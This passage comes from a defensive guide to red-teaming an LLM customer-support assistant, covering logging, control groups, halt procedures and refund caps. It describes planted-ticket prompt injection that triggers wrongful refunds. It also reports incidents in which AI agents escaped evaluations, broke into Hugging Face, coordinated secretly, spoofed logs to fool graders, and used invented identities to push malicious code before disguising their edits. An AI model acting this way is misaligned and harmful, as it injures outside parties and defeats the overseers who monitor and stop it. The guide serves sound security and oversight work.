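| Prompts and outputs | Customers' messages and the assistant's replies | A customer types "I am a supervisor" and asks for a late refund | A planted ticket, because the customer who triggers it types only an innocent complaint |
| Retrieved documents | The tickets and records that the software adds to the model's text | Customer B's record turns up in Customer A's conversation | An instruction typed straight into the chat |
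| Tool calls | The tool, the order number, the amount and the result | A refund goes to an order that belongs to somebody else | The assistant reads out an address that was already in its text |
| Identity records | Logins, permissions and the account behind each request | A thief logs in with a support agent's password at 3 a.m. | A thief uses his own customer account |
| Host logs | Programs that start and files that change on a server | An intruder edits the system prompt on the server | Anything that happens through the ordinary chat |
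| Network logs | Which machines connect, when, and how much data they send | A copy of the ticket archive leaves for an unknown address | A refund request, which takes its usual route to the payment service |

For the planted kettle ticket, the chat log contains a polite complaint and the tool log contains a $200 refund, which is within the limit. Only the retrieval record contains the instruction. A defender has to combine all three to see the whole attack, so the software should attach the same conversation number to every record, including the request it sends to the payment system.

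The logs also need to include what the software refused. A commentary in SC Media by the co-founder of Pillar Security, a vendor, recommends logs that let staff reconstruct what an agent attempted, what the controls allowed and what they blocked. If a planted ticket works one time in 20, a thief fails 19 times on average before the first payment, and each failure is a chance to catch him only if the company records it.

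### The defenders' view and the control group's view

The exercise tests whether defenders would notice an attack from their telemetry, so they should see only what they would see on an ordinary day after launch. The control group needs to see more to keep the exercise safe, including the list of test accounts, the testers' notes on every attempt, the hidden tag on test activity, the mail queue and the running total of refunds.

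Giving the defenders the control group's view would spoil the measurement. They could filter the logs by the hidden tag and find every attack within an hour, and the company might conclude that they would catch a real thief, whose activity would have no tag. Temporary logging can cause the same problem. Suppose the application engineer switches on detailed logging for two weeks so that he can replay attacks. If the defenders can search those logs, they may find planted tickets that they would miss after he switches the logging off. He should either leave it on permanently or keep those logs out of their view.

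Removing the control group's own view of the exercise is dangerous because the group would then depend on the defenders' alerts. If the assistant emailed a real customer, the control group would find out only if the defenders noticed, and nobody yet knows how reliably they would.

A three-person firm can't keep the defenders' view separate from the safety view, because the developer who runs the test environment is also the only person who reads the logs. Such a firm should keep the safety view, because an email sent while nobody is monitoring the exercise can harm someone outside the firm. It should give up on measuring how well it detects an attack it doesn't expect, since a poor estimate of its own alertness is acceptable.

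If the exercise uses a copy of the assistant and the copy's logs don't reach the defenders' screens, they will miss every attack and the company won't learn how well they detect attacks. If the logs are labeled "test", the defenders may ignore them. The security engineer can send the logs through the usual channels under a neutral name, and the head of security can truthfully ask the staff to monitor a new version of the assistant as they would a live service. A defender who then spots a run of refunds may try to freeze payments on the live system, so someone from the control group has to be reachable whenever attacks are running.

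### Unannounced, partly announced and open exercises

| Exercise | What the defenders know | What it can measure | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unannounced | Nothing | Whether they notice an attack on an ordinary day, and what they do next | They may respond as if to a real emergency |
| Partly announced | An exercise will take place in November, but not on which days or by what methods | Whether they can find an attack that they half expect | They watch more closely than usual, which improves the result |
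| Open | The plan, the times and the accounts | Whether the logs and alert rules can reveal each attack | It gives no evidence that anybody would have noticed unprompted |

The managers deciding on refunds need to know whether anyone would notice a theft, so at least part of the support-assistant exercise has to be unannounced. An announced exercise is better for repairing alerts, because testers and defenders can repeat an attack together until a rule catches it. The company can fit both into its fortnight if the testers attack without notice in the first week and replay the successful attacks with the defenders in the second. The reverse order would teach the defenders what to look for before anyone had measured whether they notice attacks unprompted. A partial announcement makes sense where a false alarm could do damage, for example if the defenders can shut down a live payment system.

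Even in an unannounced exercise, somebody senior on the defenders' side has to know. GitLab's *Red Team Rules of Engagement*, part of the software company's public handbook, requires approval for every "stealth operation" from at least one manager of the security incident response staff, the senior manager responsible for the red team, and everyone the plan names as a "trusted participant". Together, the trusted participants are close to a control group.

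GitLab's defenders agree not to search the red team's laptops, cloud project, private software projects, or private chat channels and messages. Otherwise they could uncover an operation by reading the attackers' plans, which a real intruder wouldn't leave within reach. If an alert leads to one of those laptops, the defenders may still investigate it. For the support assistant, the equivalent places would be the exercise folder, the testers' chat channel and the list of test accounts.

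The red team may not mislead the defenders through official channels or its members' own accounts, and it tries not to set off emergency call-outs at weekends or on holidays. Avoiding these call-outs is considerate to the staff, but it means the exercise can't show how well they detect attacks at those times. The automated testers on the support assistant run overnight, so the head of security has to decide beforehand whether the alerts they trigger should wake anyone.

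A defender who finds something suspicious needs a way to ask whether it is part of a test. At GitLab, security directors and more senior staff can ask in a private channel at any time, and other managers can file a request. When someone asks through the proper channel, the red team pauses its stealth activity until there is a definite answer. If the suspicious activity isn't the red team's, the person asking can insist that the pause continue until the matter is resolved. If it is, the team follows a plan it wrote before the operation. It may continue in secret while a trusted participant keeps the response in proportion, continue openly, surrender only the access the defenders found, or stop altogether.

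GitLab's red team doesn't always report a flaw immediately, so that the defenders have a realistic chance to detect someone exploiting it. It does report immediately when the flaw is exposed to the public, an attacker could realistically exploit it, and the damage would affect the business or reveal sensitive data. By that test, the testers can wait until the end of the first week to report a planted ticket that works only on the unlaunched assistant. If they discover that any customer can open Customer B's record on the ordinary website, they should report it immediately, even though this ends the surprise.

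These are one company's rules for a conventional red team that attacks its whole network. They don't cover LLM applications, but the arrangements between attackers and defenders don't depend on the target.

### Sixty attempts and twelve successes

Suppose the testers make 60 attempts in the first week and 12 succeed. The lead then gives the defenders the time, account and result of each success, and the defenders search their records. They find that three of the attacks raised an alert, six were logged but raised no alert, and three were not recorded at all.

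The three alerts came from a rule that flags any account with more than five refunds in a day. The rule works, so the company should look at what happened after the alerts. If an alert arrived at 10:05 and a defender opened it at 16:30, the thief had more than six hours to continue. To fix this, the company should decide who reads such alerts, how quickly, and whether that person can suspend refunds without asking anyone.

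The six attacks that raised no alert used planted tickets to trigger refunds on other people's orders. The logs contained both the order's owner and the customer in the chat, but no rule compared them. The security engineer can write one and replay the six attacks to check it. She should also run it over a month of ordinary logs, because the defenders will soon stop reading its alerts if it flags 200 legitimate refunds a day.

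In the three attacks that left no trace, the assistant gave Customer B's address to Customer A. The company doesn't store the assistant's replies, for privacy reasons, and doesn't log what the software retrieves. A new alert rule would have nothing to search, so the application engineer has to add a log. The software could log the customer number of every record it gives the model, along with the number of the customer in the chat. A mismatch would reveal the leak without the company having to store the conversation.

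The flaw behind each of the 12 attacks also needs fixing, since better detection doesn't stop the next payment. The lead should check the 48 failed attempts as well, because an alert on one gives the defenders time to act before another succeeds.

The lead should describe which methods the defenders missed rather than report a detection rate of 25%. With only 12 successful attacks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 57%, and even this assumes that the attacks were independent, when several may have been versions of one trick. He should also explain that the six attacks the defenders found in the logs had triggered no alerts, and that they found them only after he told them when to look.

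### Who noticed the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI models running as agents broke into Hugging Face while looking for solutions to a test of their ability to exploit software flaws. OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows who noticed what.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Evaluations were still running in June |
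| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged a scan of the research network | Responders traced it to the evaluation and found the message board; on-call staff advised that the run needn't stop |
| 5 July | Monitoring raised an alert after a shared internal service failed late on 4 July | Responders found that agents had gained administrator control, took the service offline and revoked credentials; cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
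| 16 July | Hugging Face announced an attack by an unknown party's agent | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual identity-related requests | OpenAI investigated and stopped the evaluation |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company | The two companies compared their findings and connected the cases |

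The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July. The company detected and contained the attack without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

OpenAI's tools had raised two alerts before the intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these and other signals as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of them could have prompted an earlier response. On 27 June, the responders correctly identified the source of the scan, but knowing that it came from an evaluation probably made it look less serious. After the alert of 5 July, the leaders responsible for detection and response still didn't appreciate the importance of the message board.

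The defenders of the support assistant could make the same mistake. Once they know an exercise is running, they can easily attribute any strange refund to the red team. The control group has to confirm that a tester caused the refund and then check whether the rules of engagement allowed it.

Several kinds of record helped investigators reconstruct the intrusion. Hugging Face pieced together more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI had preserved the storage of the internal service that failed on 4 July, and also recovered files from the outside account. Credentials in those files matched ones Hugging Face had already replaced during its response. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI later searched millions of past runs, including its models'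 written reasoning, for similar behaviour.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) provides a partial check. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. They state that OpenAI made no redactions important to their conclusions beyond those noted in their report. The contractor's summary of the findings (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in supposedly separate environments used the message board between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI chose those dates as the scope of the incident, so the account of the earlier alerts rests largely on OpenAI's own report.

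This was a capability evaluation, so the models were the attackers and ran with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's products include a system that reviews risky tool calls before they run. The company says that in preliminary experiments this system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested, but the evaluation didn't use it. A company testing its own application can avoid leaving out such monitoring by running the exercise with the same monitors it will use on customers' conversations.

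### The objection about identity records

In October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary practices that list four layers to monitor: the model, the harness (the software that connects a model to its tools), the host and the network. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by a co-founder of the security vendor Mitiga, objects that the list omits identity records, such as access tokens and the permissions that people grant to software. A deployed agent acts through these permissions. The systems that receive its requests write the identity records, so this evidence doesn't depend on what the agent reports.

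The author may have a commercial interest, but the Hugging Face case supports his argument. Identity-related requests triggered the 19 July alert, and matching credentials connected the two investigations. Host and network logs often include account names, but only if somebody has set them up to do so, and naming identity separately in the list takes little effort.

The objection is even stronger for the support assistant. A successful refund attack may cause no unusual activity on the host or network, because the assistant uses its ordinary login and connection. All customers currently share one service account, so identity records will help only once each request carries the customer's identity.

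### Who may read the records, and for how long

Prompts are the most private kind of telemetry, because customers type things into a chat that they would never put in a form. Defenders rarely need to read them to notice a run of refunds. Their usual screen can show the time, account, tool and amount. When an alert gives them a reason to read a conversation, they can record the reason and open that one conversation. Software can search for canary phrases without anyone reading the prompts.

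Each person should have the access their job requires and no more. Testers need the results of their own attempts, and the application engineer needs the full text that the software assembled for the test accounts. The control group needs to see all test activity but has no general reason to read real customers' chats. Reports can also reveal too much. GitLab removes the names of compromised accounts and laptops from its final reports and gives the affected employee the full details of what the red team did. A support agent whom a tester deceives deserves the same treatment.

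Privacy is a reason to delete records early, but investigators may need them months later. The TechRadar article says that companies typically keep logs for 90 days. In one case it cites, a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. In another, OpenAI reported a breach in Australia to the victim after 84 days. A victim with 90 days of logs would have had six days left to search them. Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies.

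A planted ticket can cause the same difficulty. Suppose a thief files one on 9 November and the assistant first retrieves it on 15 February. With 90-day retention, the record of who filed it disappeared on 7 February. The company could delete conversation text after a month but keep logins, document numbers, tool calls and payments for a year. This would preserve the trail from the refund back to the thief, although some of the attack's wording might be lost.

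Testers should be able to read the records of their attempts but not change or delete them. Otherwise, nobody could use the records to settle a dispute about whether a tester caused a particular refund. GitLab's red team keeps its own log of techniques, times and network addresses, and the company's ordinary security software records the same activity separately, so someone can investigate if the two records differ.

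The rule matters more for automated testers. Greenblatt reports that the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to tamper with logs to trick the software that scored them. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a secondary summary, reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its graders and monitors finally read. These statements are compatible because an agent can print false output in its own transcript while a separate log remains intact. The security engineer should therefore send the support assistant's logs to a store that no tester's account can write to.

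Some exercises simulate an intruder who deletes logs to hide a theft. If the rules allow it, the testers can delete the defenders' working copy of the logs while the control group keeps another copy out of reach. The company then learns whether the defenders notice the missing logs, and it still has the evidence.

### Using a model as the monitor

People can't read every record, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that developers now commonly use a language model to review an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing from the available evidence. The institute's tests suggest that many of the properties behind it are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. The Chinese news site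 ifeng (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model could solve only those that would take about six. Newer models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. In a simulation with the weakest containment, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alert in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The monitor saw only actions, the model had its safeguards switched off, and the figure excludes the 64% of runs in which it refused. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions, and the institute still considers monitoring useful.

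A monitor can miss more violations when it has more to read. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes another test by the UK institute, in which one OpenAI model reviewed records of violations by another. It missed 19% when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. Plausible written justifications may have led the monitor to accept forbidden actions, but OpenAI's published account doesn't explain the difference. It also doesn't give the number of records, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

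The support assistant is a much simpler system, and there is no obvious reason it would hide what it does. But if the company uses a model to monitor the assistant's logs, a planted ticket could also contain text meant to make that model classify an attack as harmless. The testers should include this attack. The application engineer can replay the 12 successful attacks through the monitor, with and without the assistant's written reasoning, and mix in several hundred legitimate conversations to count false alarms.

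## The operator and the power to halt

A monitor that flags a wrongful refund doesn't prevent the next one, so the exercise needs someone to decide when it must stop and someone who knows how to stop it. In the support-assistant exercise, the platform engineer who runs the test copy is the environment operator and knows how to stop the exercise.

### What the environment operator does

The operator prepares the test environment, watches it during attacks and can cut it off from everything outside. For the support assistant, this means she can pause the refund and email queues, cancel scheduled jobs, disconnect the rented language model and close the network. She takes no part in the attacks, so she has no promising finding to lose by stopping them. Her deputy has to be able to do the same, because the automated testers run at night. Harshil Parikh of the software-security vendor Checkmarx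 compares an AI agent to a user who works nights and weekends. In Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, he says someone has to be able to stop it "immediately, without a meeting".

The word "operator" has other meanings that could cause confusion in an emergency. Conventional red teams often use it for their attackers. According to The Vanguard USA, the US agencies' voluntary practices of October 2026 use it for the organisation that runs an AI agent and sets its limits. *Securing AI testing environments*, an Australian government guide from November 2026, comes closest to the meaning here, because its operators are the people who isolate systems or stop a test. "The operator may halt the exercise" is therefore too vague, and the rules of engagement should name the operator and her deputy and give a phone number for each.

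The operator's controls have to work from outside the test environment. If she runs the halt from a machine inside it, closing the network could lock her out before she finishes, and an automated tester that had taken over the machine could block her. Her login has to be separate from the ones the halt will revoke.

### Calling a halt, carrying it out and restarting

Many people should have the authority to call a halt, because they see different signs of trouble. A tester might see a real customer's name in a reply. The finance manager might see a payment she didn't approve, and the support manager might get a call from a stranger who has received an odd email. Any of them should be able to phone the operator when they see a written stop condition, and she halts the exercise before asking questions.

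Far fewer people should have the technical ability to stop the whole environment, because someone who can disconnect the payment service can usually also reconnect it or break it by accident. The operator and her deputy are enough. Other people can have narrower controls, such as a button that lets the finance manager turn refunds off but not on again. In a firm of three, where the developer is also the operator, the founder needs a page of instructions for suspending refunds in case the developer is ill or asleep.

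The senior manager from outside the product team decides whether to restart. First, the operator has to confirm that the environment is safe, and the owners of the affected data and actions have to agree to the restart. The test lead shouldn't decide, because he has lost time and wants results. The operator shouldn't decide alone either, because she can tell whether the network is closed but not whether the company should risk customers' money again.

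Under the EU's Delegated Regulation 2025/1190, the leader of the control team (the regulation's name for the control group) may suspend a threat-led penetration test in exceptional circumstances, when the test risks damaging data or assets or disrupting important services. In these tests, testers imitate real attackers against a financial firm's live systems. If a test can't otherwise continue, the leader may, with the supervising authority's prior approval, switch to a limited exercise in which attackers and defenders work together. The regulation follows TIBER-EU, the European Central Bank's framework for such tests.

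Giving one person the power to halt makes sense for a secret test, since few people know there is anything to suspend. During the unannounced week of the support-assistant exercise, the defenders can't call off a test they don't know about, but they can suspend refunds as they would in a real theft. The control group can then decide whether to halt everything else. The company also needs a way to stop automated testers, because a leader can't halt them with a phone call.

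### What a slow halt costs

Suppose the finance manager has allowed five real refunds to a company-controlled account, and the operator has connected the payment service for them. Nobody has switched off the overnight attack tool, which finds a wording that works, and the assistant starts issuing three wrongful $200 refunds a minute. The test orders still contain real customers' payment details, so the money goes to them.

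The company loses $600 a minute. If the staff take 10 minutes to notice, five to decide and five to stop the payments, the loss is up to $12,000. The company loses half of that before anyone notices. The table shows what faster arrangements would save.

| Arrangement | Minutes to detect | Minutes to decide | Minutes to stop | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The staff discuss the problem, then stop the payments by hand | 10 | 5 | 5 | $12,000 |
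| The operator may halt without asking | 10 | 1 | 5 | $9,600 |
| She also has a prepared script | 10 | 1 | 1 | $7,200 |
| A new alert also halves the detection time | 5 | 1 | 1 | $4,200 |
| The payment code stops at a total of $1,000 | None needed | None needed | None needed | $1,000 |

If the assistant issues one refund every 20 seconds, it reaches the $1,000 cap in under two minutes. Even a quick, well-prepared team loses more than $4,000.

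### The danger of needless stops

If eight people can call a halt, some of them will do so without good reason. The testers then lose an afternoon, and a halt in the unannounced week may reveal the exercise to the defenders. A manager who dislikes the findings could also use a halt to suppress them, much as the leaders in the weather-prediction case ordered the attacks to stop.

A false alarm usually costs little compared with a delayed halt. If a needless halt takes up an hour for four people at $75 an hour each, it costs $300. If real money is being lost at $600 a minute, a five-minute discussion costs $3,000. Halting at once is then cheaper on average if the chance that the alarm is real exceeds one in ten. With simulated payments, a wrongful refund costs nothing, so a tester who sees one can report it to the lead without halting the exercise. The rules should therefore require an immediate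 halt only for the stop conditions, which concern outsiders, real money, real data and failed technical limits.

In case a manager calls a halt to bury a finding, the team should record who called each halt, when and why, and include these records in the final report. A halt should only pause the exercise, and only the senior manager can cancel it. If one stop condition causes three false alarms in a week, it is better for the lead to propose clearer wording than to take away people's right to use it.

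Needless stops are more serious when the test runs on a live system, because disconnecting the assistant would cut off every customer using it. In such a test, the operator should first stop the assistant from issuing refunds, sending emails and changing addresses, but let it keep answering questions unless the answers themselves are causing harm.

### Automatic halts

An automatic halt doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem or deciding to act, but it will also act when it shouldn't. *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026), Australian guidance for governments and large companies, recommends automated responses that are approved in advance, narrow in scope and reversible by staff. The guidance covers security incidents on internet-facing systems, but its conditions suit a refund cap well. The finance manager approves the cap before the test, and the cap closes only the refund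 tool. The payment code holds any further refunds for review instead of cancelling them, so a false alarm only delays a payment.

The engineer should write the cap so that the code sets aside the money for each refund before approving it. Suppose the assistant has paid out $800 and ten refund requests totaling $2,000 arrive at the same moment. If the code checks each request against the running total before recording the others, all ten appear to fit under the cap, and the total reaches $2,800.

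A spending cap doesn't limit emails, and even one message to a stranger may be too many, so the team needs a halt that acts before the first such message leaves. The mail server already refuses any address outside the list of test inboxes. A refusal means something has gone wrong, so it can also suspend the email tool and alert the operator.

Anthropic now uses an automatic halt for behaviour that is harder to define. After its models attacked real companies during tests, it built a classifier (a program that sorts behaviour into categories) to detect when a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* quotes the company's description of the classifier, which blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic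 Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* (2026), a vendor's summary of the same announcement, adds that Anthropic requires similar monitoring from outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. Their monitoring must compare the model's actions and network traffic with the agreed scope, and any run that goes outside it must end.

Blocking a call before it runs is the most useful part of this design for a company with a refund tool. A monitor that reads the logs a minute later would let three refunds through. But a classifier can block harmless calls or allow harmful ones, whereas a cap only adds up payments, so the support assistant needs the cap first. A classifier might then help with an automated tester, which could otherwise do something that nobody thought to cap.

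### Why stopping the model is not enough

If the operator disconnects only the rented model, no new refund requests appear, but the payment system keeps paying those already in its queue. Suppose the assistant requests five refunds a minute and the payment system can pay only three. After 20 minutes, the system has paid 60 refunds and has 40 in its queue. If the operator disconnects the model at that point, the system pays the remaining 40 over the next 13 minutes, which costs another $8,000 after everybody believes the exercise has stopped.

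A login can also keep working after the model is stopped. An automated tester that has obtained the assistant's login can send refund calls itself. Changing the password may not stop it, because many systems let an open session continue until it expires. In interim advice published in August 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) counts keys, permissions and open sessions as part of the damage an agent could do. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC wants organisations to be able to halt an agent immediately, which can include restricting its network access and its communication with the model.

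### The order of a halt

| Step | What happens at the support assistant | If the team skips it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop testers and automated jobs | The lead calls off the two testers; the operator ends the attack tools and cancels their schedules | The overnight tool starts again that evening |
| Revoke credentials | The security engineer disables the test logins and the assistant's service account, and ends open sessions | A tool with an open session keeps requesting refunds |
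| Block tools | The application engineer switches off refunds, emails and address changes; the operator pauses the queues | Refunds and emails that are already waiting go out |
| Isolate the network | The operator closes every connection except her own | A program that nobody knows about keeps sending data |
| Preserve evidence | The operator copies the logs, the queues and the state of the running machines | Nobody can tell which refunds came from the test |
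| Reverse actions | The action owners recover money, restore addresses and write to anyone who received an email | Strangers keep the money, and parcels go to the wrong houses |
| Notify owners | The control group tells the data and action owners, the suppliers and any outsiders affected | A manager switches the refund tool back on |

The first four steps should take minutes, and several people can work on them at once. When real money is leaving, the operator should pause the payment queue first, because that takes her a few seconds and stops the largest loss. She should then phone the finance manager, since a bank may be able to stop a payment in the first hour but not the next day. The formal notices can wait until the team knows what happened.

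Whoever halts the exercise should cut the machines' network access rather than switch them off. This contains them just as well and preserves what is in memory, such as the commands an attack tool was about to run. The US agencies recommend preserving the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the test environment, as far as an investigation needs them. A company that rents its model doesn't have the weights, so the application engineer should record the exact version and settings instead.

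Reversing actions takes time. A halt can catch a refund halfway, when the order system shows it as paid but the money is still in the queue. The application engineer has to compare the order system's records with the queue before the finance manager recovers any money. Otherwise, the finance manager may charge customers for refunds they never received. An email can't be taken back once a stranger has read it, so the communications manager can only send another one to explain.

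Outsiders can also be the first to notice that something is wrong. Professional Security reports that the NCSC wants organisations to make it easy for others to identify where an agent's activity comes from. An outsider who can trace an odd message to the company can phone to report it, and the call may lead to a halt.

### The UK institute's incident of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had to halt an evaluation on 28 July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks, by running seven models on them 122 times in total. It had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally stop these models from helping with cyberattacks.

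In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (about 3%). These rates are only a rough guide, because most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and some later agents used what it had left behind.

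In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to persuade one of them to approve the change. When somebody challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that several cases came close and that avoiding harm in them depended on people being vigilant.

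The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of the 28th, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reading the agent's records within minutes and found the malicious change. AISI ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. According to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*, AISI disabled access to the tested models for all users later that day.

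Detection took up to three days and stopping took an hour. A faster halt procedure would have made little difference to the total time, so AISI was right to include real-time monitoring in its fixes. The alert came from the security staff's general monitoring, not from the people running the evaluation. This is a good reason to give people outside the test team the authority to call a halt.

The case also shows why ending one run may not end the problem. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and included instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found the instructions and used the accounts. AISI had to work with GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what the agents had left. Planted tickets left in the support assistant's archive pose the same danger.

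Notification was slower than containment. OpenAI says AISI told it about the incident on 3 August, six days after the alert, and OpenAI now plans clearer processes for notification and escalation. A retailer's contract with its model supplier could set a notification deadline, such as one working day.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised that, before resuming them, it would tighten control of internet access, add monitoring that can block an action during a run, and review how it designs evaluations. The review matters because some prompts had wrongly led agents to believe that no solution existed within the rules, although agents also went out of scope in runs where they had what they needed. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, about nine weeks after the alert, reports that AISI had made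 these changes with help from the NCSC and could resume most of its evaluation work.

This is mostly AISI's own account. When AISI published the report, it was still settling the scope of an independent review by METR. The agents here were the attackers and had reduced safeguards, and AISI says it can't tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. As with the Irregular cases, the lessons apply mainly to automated testers.

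### What the government guidance asks for

The Australian guide is for organisations that test what AI agents can do in cyber security, especially where the agents have tools, logins or network access. It tells them to test their emergency shutdown, ensure operators can isolate systems or stop the test, and use short-lived logins that they can revoke quickly. It also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. All of this applies to a company with a support assistant too, because a refund tool that can't be switched off is dangerous whoever built the model.

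The US practices cover more of the process, though they are meant for developers and testers of highly capable agents. The Vanguard USA reports that they call for shutdown policies for unintended activity, failed controls, and monitors that stop working or have been tampered with. A broken monitor is easy to overlook as a reason to stop. If the support assistant's payment log stops recording at 2:00, nobody would know whether the automated tester had done something wrong, so the operator's software should pause the tester until the log is working again.

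The agencies want organisations to have both people and AI systems attack their controls before relying on them, but to use AI systems for this only where actions outside their scope couldn't harm critical systems. The draft rules for the support assistant already limit overnight automated testers to simulated payments. The rules should also require the operator to stop those testers before she connects the real payment service, which would have prevented the $12,000 loss.

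A company should base its stop conditions on results, such as real money reaching the wrong person, whatever the cause, rather than copy the US definition of an incident. That definition covers significant actions that neither the organisation running the agent nor an adversary told it to take. TechRadar points out that this excludes anything an agent does because of a prompt injection. A refund triggered by a planted ticket therefore wouldn't count, and a company that halted only for incidents under the US definition would let the assistant go on paying.

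### Practising the halt

Most companies may not know whether their halt works. ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems, polled more than 3,500 such professionals. Over half didn't know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system during a security incident, and only 12% said it regularly tested its shutdown or override procedures. Norton (2026), vice chief of ISACA's board, reports these figures in *The AI incident response plan most organisations still don’t have*. The poll measures what people know about their employers, so some organisations may be better prepared than their staff realise, but a halt is of limited use during an incident if the staff don't know about it.

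Practice can start with a tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through an incident. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, ran two in 2025 about a loss of control at an AI laboratory. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* concludes that monitoring and response lagged well behind what the models could do. A tabletop exercise for the support assistant would take an hour and might reveal that nobody has the finance manager's mobile number, but it can't reveal technical faults such as a payment queue that doesn't respond to the pause command.

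For that, the team has to stop something real. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a stand-down drill, in which an organisation tells an agent to stop, then checks that it has stopped all activity and can no longer reach any system. The article recommends running the drill with agents working together, because testing them one at a time can miss what they do as a group, as the joint attack on Hugging Face showed. It also recommends giving agents no access to systems until the organisation is sure they will obey.

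Drilling the halt is a good idea, but requiring certainty that it will work is too high a standard. A halt that fails one time in four would still pass ten drills in a row about 6% of the time, so drills are better at finding faults than at proving that none remain. The halt also should not depend on an agent's obedience. If the operator can cut off the agent's tools and network access, the halt works whether or not the agent cooperates.

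On the day before the first attack, the lead could set up a halt drill by starting two copies of the automated tester, queuing 20 simulated refunds and 20 emails to test inboxes, and scheduling a job for 2:00 the next morning. A tester then phones the operator without warning. The team measures the time from the call to the last refund, tries the old logins, and checks in the morning whether the job ran. If the last refund went out after nine minutes and the plan assumed five, the extra four minutes at $600 a minute come to $2,400. The deputy should repeat the drill at night, when she may be working from a laptop at home.

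### Restarting

Under the US practices, organisations should check that the monitors, logs, list of permitted connections and shutdown controls work before agents start again, and senior leaders should be satisfied with the remaining risk. For the support assistant, the security engineer issues new logins instead of reactivating the old ones, and the application engineer removes any planted tickets and clears the queues. The operator then repeats the network check she made before the exercise began.

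The team needs an explanation of what went wrong as well as these checks. When OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, its leaders still hadn't understood the importance of the agents' message board, and the attack on Hugging Face began four days later. The senior manager should ask the lead what the team still can't explain. If nobody knows how the overnight tool reached the payment service, closing that connection may leave another one open.

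A restart can be gradual. AISI resumed most but not all of its work. The retailer could begin with one human tester, simulated payments and the operator watching for an hour. The automated testers would come back next, at first only during office hours. The real payment service would come last, for the five approved refunds, with the automated testers switched off and the $1,000 cap in place.
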